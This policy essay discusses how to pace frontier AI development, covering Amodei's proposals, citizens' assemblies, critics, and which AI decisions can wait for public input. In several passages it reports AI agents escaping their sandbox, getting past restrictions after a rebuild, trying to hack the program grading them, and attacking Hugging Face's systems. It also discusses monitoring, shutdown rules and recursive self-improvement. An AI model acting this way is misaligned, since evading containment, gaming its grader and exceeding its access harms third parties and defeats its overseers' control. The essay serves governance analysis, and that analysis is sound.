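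One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, so by the summer it was advancing much faster. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

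Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors lasting access to its systems, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
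3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

"Democratic" in the second step describes the countries where the companies are based and does not mean that their citizens would choose the limits. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, but the public has no defined role in any of the three steps.

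*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details. Their support did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

### The proposal for a global witness

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who argues that large and varied groups reason well, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, replied on 23 September. Three years earlier, they and Andrew Sorota had called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). Their reply, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that the chief executives can't simply agree to slow down, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear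 each other. American companies and officials also use fear of China as their main argument against binding regulation at home.

Landemore and Tang compare AI development to a stag hunt, a game theory problem taken from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone would prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. In their comparison, the stag is a slower and safer AI industry, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

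The numbers below are invented, and show how much the first player values each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival slows down is p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. If a trustworthy observer raised a player's estimate of p from 50% to 80%, that would be enough to change the decision without anyone forcing the players to cooperate.

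Trust is harder to build when there are more players. If a company has five rivals and is 90% confident that each will slow down, the chance that all five will is about 59% (0.9⁵). That is too low if one company racing is enough to spoil the result for everyone.

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Embedded evaluators can provide some of the verification. But the companies choose these evaluators and write the thresholds used to judge models, so the evaluators' reports would not reassure a rival company or government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Patel and Wilson (2025) made a similar argument the year before in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

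### Landemore's own doubts about time

A month earlier, Landemore had written in Noema that the world may not have time for such an assembly. If there were a few years, she would prefer to hold in-person discussions in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. Because the danger might arrive sooner, she proposed three stages, each of which could revise or replace the one before.

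| Stage | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | AI systems ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, then draft a statement | A first draft within months |
| Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with each other, with AI systems as facilitators | Slower, but still meant to be quick |
| Local, national and global assemblies | Citizens meet in person and online, with referendums where possible | Several years |

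The result would be a set of principles that no court could enforce. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though many governments violate it. She also suggests that countries and companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips, but governments would have to agree to impose those penalties.

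This staged plan is a sensible answer to the objection that assemblies are slow, because a rough early statement is more useful than a perfect one that arrives too late. But the August and September proposals conflict. Landemore wanted OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to run the first consultation, since only they can reach a billion people quickly. She and Tang later argued that a credible witness has to be independent of those companies. The version that could be ready within months would therefore be the least convincing to a rival.

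DemNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, suggests that they may be a deliberate way to slow things down just enough to make legitimate and safe decisions. This argument is persuasive only if development pauses while the assembly deliberates, and under Landemore's plan it would continue by default.

### Critics of voluntary oversight

Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, criticised Amodei's plan before Landemore and Tang published theirs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is probably sincere, but that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines.

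Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises fairly junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside its employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the industry pays evaluators enough to prevent this, they depend on it for their income. Karpf's cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron's fraud came to light.

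Citizens chosen by lot would be harder to capture, because few of them could expect a job at an AI company and they would serve for a limited time. But they would learn about the models mainly from the evaluators. If Karpf is right about the evaluators, even honest members would be relying on unreliable evidence, and adding more members would not make the assembly better informed.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, takes a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. He calls the companies' voluntary commitments a start, but concludes that safety also needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

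Events in late September supported these critics. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts that President Trump warned AI companies that the government could use its criminal and regulatory powers against any attempt to slow development. Later that month, the heads of the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that let them meet regularly to set safety standards. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it was investigating several of the companies. Austin argues that this leaves officials free to approve cooperation they like and punish any slowdown they oppose.

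OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up their own body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves. Austin points out that nobody would supervise the AI companies' body, unlike FINRA, which a government agency supervises. The public had no part in any of these negotiations. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

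Other critics question assemblies themselves. Drawing on a paper with Hahrie Han, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that a group chosen by lot provides information about what the public might think. The public has not authorised the group's members to decide anything and can't hold them to account, because the group has usually broken up before most people hear its conclusions. A company or government can then ignore any conclusion it dislikes.

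Farrell also notes that the companies consult the public on only some questions. In 2023 OpenAI offered to fund experiments in democratic decision-making about matters such as how chatbots should discuss public figures, but it did not offer the public a say in who decides when to release a new model or who receives the money. Most exercises since then have been similarly limited, except for the European code, which was backed by a law.

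Landemore partly accepts this. She advised OpenAI on the 2023 programme, which chose ten teams from almost 1,000 applicants, and writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The national and global assemblies she proposes would also need official standing, public money and a commitment from governments to act on the results.

### Could an assembly provide the assurance?

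Landemore and Tang's argument depends on each side preferring a shared slowdown to winning alone. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 5 in the earlier example instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that. According to Hendrix, Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If Trump meant it, the American government does not see the race as a stag hunt. For the companies, the threat of prosecution also makes a shared slowdown less attractive. If that reduced its value from 4 to less than 3, they would do better to race even if they trusted each other completely.

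However, leaders may not mean everything they say to reporters. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, which would be pointless if neither saw any benefit in cooperation. Their incentives could also change after a serious accident. An assembly might help change them by showing leaders that voters in many countries would support a slowdown, though polls already provide some evidence of that.

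Even in a true stag hunt, where each company would rather hold back if the others do, an assembly acting as a witness has to know what the companies are doing. It could not tell by itself whether one had secretly trained a stronger model. It would need evaluators inside every major developer, including Chinese ones, and records of how much computing power each was using. It would also need the reports quickly, because a company that learns after four months that its rival has been racing may already have lost its lead.

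It would be hard to find members whom both the American and Chinese governments believed. In a global assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American. American officials might object to that imbalance, and might suspect Beijing of pressuring the Chinese members. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about evaluators based in California. The assembly has to convince the companies and governments that are racing, rather than people who already trust it because it represents humanity.

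An assembly would also have to keep watching for years, but most disband after making their recommendations. A permanent body could replace its members regularly, as the citizens' assembly in Paris does, while a professional staff kept the records. Existing United Nations bodies might host it. The UN set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in 2025, and the Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizens to deliberate in that dialogue. But a UN body would answer to national governments, which conflicts with the independence that Landemore and Tang want.

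A global assembly could be effective without enforcement power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish countries that break nuclear rules either, but treaties give its inspectors the right to visit nuclear sites, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. The inspections mattered because inspectors had a right to access and other governments were prepared to act on their findings. A global assembly would have neither advantage unless governments gave it a similar right and were willing to act on what it found.

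Without them, an assembly could not provide the assurance that Landemore and Tang claim for it. It could still help in a way evaluators can't, by proposing a limit that no company or government wrote for its own benefit. Evaluators now measure each developer against that developer's own thresholds. If two rivals adopted the assembly's limit instead, their evaluators could at least check both against the same standard.

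## Which AI decisions can wait for the public

A limit proposed by a citizens' assembly would settle only some of the decisions AI companies make. Companies also choose when to train a stronger model, whether their own staff may use it first, and what to do if it escapes. Some of these choices could wait for months of discussion, but others have to be made before anyone could call a meeting.

### Eight decisions and four questions

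The first table applies the four questions from the earlier cases to eight decisions about AI. The entries are judgements based mainly on events in 2026.

| Decision | How fast harm can grow | Can anyone undo it? | Default | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the tolerable risk | Over months, as models improve | Yes | Companies apply their own limits | Very little |
| Writing legal thresholds and red lines | Over months | Yes, by changing the law | Development continues | Details of some dangerous tests |
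| Starting a larger training run | Over weeks | Mostly, by stopping the run | The company starts when it is ready | Training methods and security measures |
| Using a new model inside the company | Possibly within days | Only partly | Staff start using it | Most of the evidence |
| General release | Over days or weeks | Partly, by withdrawing access | The model stays unreleased | Some test results |
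| Publishing model weights | Over months, as people adapt the model | No | The weights stay private | Some test results |
| Disclosing AI-found software flaws | Within hours, if attackers find out | No | The flaw stays open | How to exploit it, until someone repairs it |
| Containing an escaped or stolen model | Within minutes or hours | Often not | The model keeps running | How it escaped, until someone closes the route |

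The form of participation that suits a decision depends partly on how much time there is. When there is too little time to consult people, they can still have a say by authorising action in advance.

| Decision | Time available | Who decides now | Participation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | Several months | Companies, mostly by implication | Citizens' assembly, then a vote in the legislature |
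| Thresholds and red lines | Months for the law, weeks for technical updates | Companies, with some legal duties | Legislature, with public comment on changes |
| Larger training run | Weeks | Company executives | Conditions set by law beforehand |
| Internal use | Days or weeks | Company executives | A compulsory wait set by law, with outside evaluators |
| General release | Weeks | Company executives, with some government intervention | A regulator's public meeting |
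| Publishing weights | Months | The developer | Public hearings before a regulator decides |
| Software flaws | Hours or days to tell the maker, months to tell everyone | Whoever finds the flaw | A public rule on deadlines |
| Escaped or stolen model | Minutes or hours | Company security staff | Advance authorisation and a published review |

### Tolerable risk and the law

In autumn 2026, a House of Commons committee took up the question of who should set the tolerable risk in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The committee's eleven MPs, from three parties, write that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

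That would take the decision away from companies, but ordinary people would influence it mainly by voting. A citizens' assembly could advise ministers without delaying them much. The committee also wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global convention on AI safety. An assembly that began early in the year could report in time to inform the British position.

Another gap is that the UK AI Security Institute has no power to restrict a dangerous model or halt its deployment. It tests models only because companies let it, and if a developer disagrees that its model is dangerous, the institute can't make it act. A new law could fix this for models on sale in Britain, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Parliament could not stop them from training a model elsewhere.

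Congress has jurisdiction over more of the developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

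If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, agents could have that ability before most of the act takes effect. Congress could reduce the danger by making a few simple duties, such as reporting incidents, apply immediately.

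The time a new regulator needs to start up also weakens the argument that participation is too slow. The Cambridge board deliberated for about four months. An assembly that took twice as long to recommend a limit on tolerable risk could finish well before the regulator was ready to enforce it, in which case consulting the public would add no delay.

Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This would let voters in a state such as California demand more caution while Congress was still debating, though companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

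The public can say what AI it would never accept without knowing how to measure it, but a law that enforces such a red line has to define what it bans. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to the magazine Reason, it would make some of today's AI illegal. Legislators would need to find out whether the public wants to ban those systems before turning a popular principle into a criminal offence.

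### Thresholds that go out of date

AI is changing so quickly that a technical rule can be obsolete before it takes effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

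Companies also release new models faster than most public bodies can report on them. Google DeepMind released four in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5.2 in November, and two other versions in between.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve future ones | 14 days |
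| The Commons committee's work, from its first hearing to its report | 36 days |
| Anthropic's delay before training its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Four model releases by Google DeepMind | 7 weeks |
| Deliberation by the Cambridge board | About 4 months |
| Drafting of the EU code of practice | About 9 months |
| American companies' lead over Chinese ones, according to Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
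| Start-up period for most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months |

The House of Commons committee shows that elected politicians can move quickly. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard on its first day from four AI companies, the AI Security Institute, senior officials, and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It published its recommendations five weeks later. Turning them into law will take much longer, and the committee thinks regulation needs to become more flexible.

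One way to limit progress would be to cap a measurement that is hard to argue about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score generally means a more capable model. He published a graph showing that the underlying measure had improved much faster over the past year or so.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit but warns that companies could get around it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. The limit would also miss improvements made after the first stage of training.

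Tests of dangerous capabilities are better kept out of the public's part of the decision, because companies may find ways around them. An assembly could set the highest tolerable chance of a catastrophe, and a regulator could change the tests whenever they stopped working. Britain's limits for nuclear risk follow the same principle. They have lasted more than thirty years, while engineers have changed how they estimate the risk.

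The division is less clear for AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, so two competent regulators could turn the same tolerable risk into very different tests. Legislators should therefore require the regulator to publish its reasons and take comments on major changes. When tightening a test, the regulator could apply the new version first and take comments afterwards.

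### Starting a larger training run

In November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

Companies had already shown that they could interrupt training. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported that month. Each company decided when to stop and restart.

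Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks it will make little difference. Its model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay and can use what they find when training begins.

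These two views are compatible. A six-week delay could hurt one company and still have almost no effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model. It could also improve safety without slowing the field, if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal.

If one company delays, its rivals may just catch up. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made this point in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. A report summarised by Fudan University also concludes that one laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone than several would by pausing together.

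The objection that delay lets competitors catch up rules out a public consultation on each company's training runs. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and waited four months for a citizens' assembly, it would fall behind before the assembly reported. The objection is much weaker against a law that applies to every developer in the country, because none of them would fall behind the others.

Foreign rivals would still gain ground if American companies slowed down. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer valuable secrets to steal. This is plausible, though Chinese companies also do their own research, so they would probably narrow the gap.

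Amodei and the forecasters disagree mainly about how much that matters. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, resuming slowly if China refused. It would be reasonable to ask voters to choose between those risks, but their choice would have to cover the whole industry. For an individual training run, the law could set conditions in advance, such as a minimum standard of security, and an inspector could check them in the weeks before training starts.

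### Releasing a model and sharing out its benefits

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted them to start repairing the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

This was a sensible compromise between full release and none, but Anthropic alone chose who would benefit first. Should a hospital get access before a bank, or a volunteer who maintains free software before a large company? Similar questions arise when a vaccine is scarce, and the US National Academies consulted the public on that order of priority in 2020. A regulator could consult people on a general order of priority now and apply it to the next restricted model within hours.

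A company can partly reverse a general release, because customers use the model on the company's computers. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Withdrawing a model prevents further misuse, but it can't take back a weapon design or malicious code that a user has already obtained.

Waiting is safe for the public before a model is released, since outsiders can't use it yet. A regulator could therefore follow the example of the first American Covid vaccine, which took three weeks from application to authorisation, including a public meeting. The company would publish its main results, outsiders could question them, and the regulator would decide by a set date. Three weeks is still a long time for a company that releases a new version every two months, so small updates would need a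 shorter review.

Waiting also delays AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual output by up to £38 billion each year. A six-week delay to all of that growth would lower output in each later year by about £4.4 billion, and a three-day delay would lower it by about £0.3 billion.

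How much is lost depends on what the delay holds back. If Anthropic's pause in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably doesn't postpone cures by much more, because both depend on the same progress. People can also keep using existing models during the pause. Critics who say that a pause does nothing for safety can't easily claim that it also sacrifices years of medical progress. A pause long enough to make a large difference to safety would cause a more serious loss, and an assembly would need to weigh that loss against the gain in safety.

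The committee thinks caution may even speed up adoption, because people and businesses won't use AI they don't trust. That is possible, but a needlessly slow review would leave them without useful AI to adopt.

### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, remove its safeguards and share copies. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them as it could a model that runs only on its own computers. The Commons committee therefore recommends stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

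The committee notes that Chinese developers are publishing more of their models' weights. These models are cheap and easy to adopt, and researchers and small companies can adapt them without a large company's permission. But Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an ability that an American company restricts today could be freely available in about a year. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

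Publishing a model's weights is therefore well suited to a longer public process. A developer can first offer the model on its own computers, where it can correct mistakes, and publish the weights several months later if no serious problem appears. During the wait, people would have most of the benefits, and a regulator could hold hearings where researchers and small companies explain what they would lose.

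However, a hearing in London or Washington can't delay a publication in China. If a foreign developer releases a dangerous model, the public has to decide how to prepare for it, for example by paying for faster software repairs. Consulting people about a ban would waste time if anyone could already download the model.

### Flaws found by AI

A public debate about a particular software flaw would reveal it to attackers. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026 was in software made by JFrog. The agents used it on 26 June, and OpenAI had told JFrog by 8 July. The right people to consult at that stage were the engineers who could repair it.

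The public can still help decide how long people who find software flaws should wait before publishing them, though AI has made the usual 90 days harder to meet. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Publishing the rest after a fixed period would put pressure on the maintainers, but many are volunteers who couldn't repair so many flaws in time.

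Legislators might do more good by deciding who pays to fix the software flaws that AI models find. They could require an AI company to fund maintainers when its model finds more flaws than they can handle. That decision can wait for a normal public debate, as long as companies keep reporting flaws privately in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has published a detailed account of when it noticed and how it responded.

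| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, but those in charge don't know how the agents are communicating |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system, and agents get past the restrictions again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
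| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

OpenAI issued a public statement only two days after the alert, but the alert came eight days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after the first signs. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. As with Britain's lockdown, public consultation did not contribute to the delay.

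OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A mistaken pause would interrupt some research for a few hours, but agents left running after a real alert could reach another company's systems.

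No form of public participation can be completed in 30 minutes. But the public could have a say in whether such a rule is compulsory, how soon a company must warn its victims, and who can order a shutdown if the company refuses. Mandatory incident reporting is among the ten gaps the Commons committee identified. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, but another company might not.

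There is more time to decide whether to resume a training run than whether to stop one. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, was still on hold on 26 August, 38 days after the alert. Waiting was safe because the run had stopped, so a regulator could have used those weeks to hear from Hugging Face, outside experts and the public about what OpenAI should fix before resuming.

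Public scrutiny followed. On 4 September, the chair of another Commons committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* came out in November, 120 days after OpenAI's disclosure and after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The review was quick for Parliament and could still shape the law, but it came too late to affect either release.

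A stolen model would be harder to contain than the agents in July. OpenAI could quarantine the model behind the attack because OpenAI still controlled the computers running it. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, the company can't turn off their copies, so the most important public decision is how well companies must protect the weights before a theft.

### Using a new model to build the next one

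Internal use is the hardest of the eight decisions. A company can put a new model to work on AI research as soon as it finishes training, before outsiders know the model exists. If the model finds a better training method, its developers will still know the method after they delete the model. The model's successor may then improve the next model in the same way, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

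Rules that apply only at release can miss models used internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use, so a duty to seek approval before release would not have covered it. The public learned what the model could do only after it had helped attack another company. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal use and training as a separate gap.

Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. A company can still release the model to customers during the wait, so the wait withholds fewer benefits than a delay in training or release would.

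Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Delays full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Delays the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limit of 15% on the share of computing power used for research into new capabilities | Delays the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress, by about a year |

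Lifland made the first two estimates, and Larsen and Dean made the third in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or from its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

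A short wait seems unlikely to achieve what Amodei wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither version of the waiting period is close to that long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Even if every wait added its full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

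Fourteen days is also too short for useful outside scrutiny. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out almost four months after the date it assessed. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give embedded evaluators time to examine a model and a regulator time to hear objections, but an assembly would barely have recruited its members by then.

The public therefore has to take part earlier. An assembly could recommend how much risk from self-improving AI is tolerable, and legislators could make the wait compulsory. The wait should end only when evaluators confirm that the model meets the conditions, rather than automatically after a set number of days. If the evaluators were too cautious, the company's research would slow, but customers could keep using the model.

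Companies could weaken such a rule by improving a model in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. To enforce the rule, an agency would need the power to judge the small steps by their combined effect, and someone inside the company would have to check what staff were using the model for. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every improvement.

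Secrecy is a further obstacle, because an explanation of how a model speeds up research could help a rival do the same. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies instead regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% for research into new capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Citizens could debate whether that division is reasonable without seeing any code. The figures would not reveal a sudden breakthrough that needed little computing power, so evaluators would still have to watch for one.

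Someone must also have the authority to stop a developer from going ahead. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a clear process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is so poor. If evaluators disagree about a model on the last day of the wait, officials will have to choose between them using evidence that most people can't see. A public rule that extends the wait whenever evaluators disagree would at least let voters decide in advance whether they would rather risk waiting too long or going ahead too soon.
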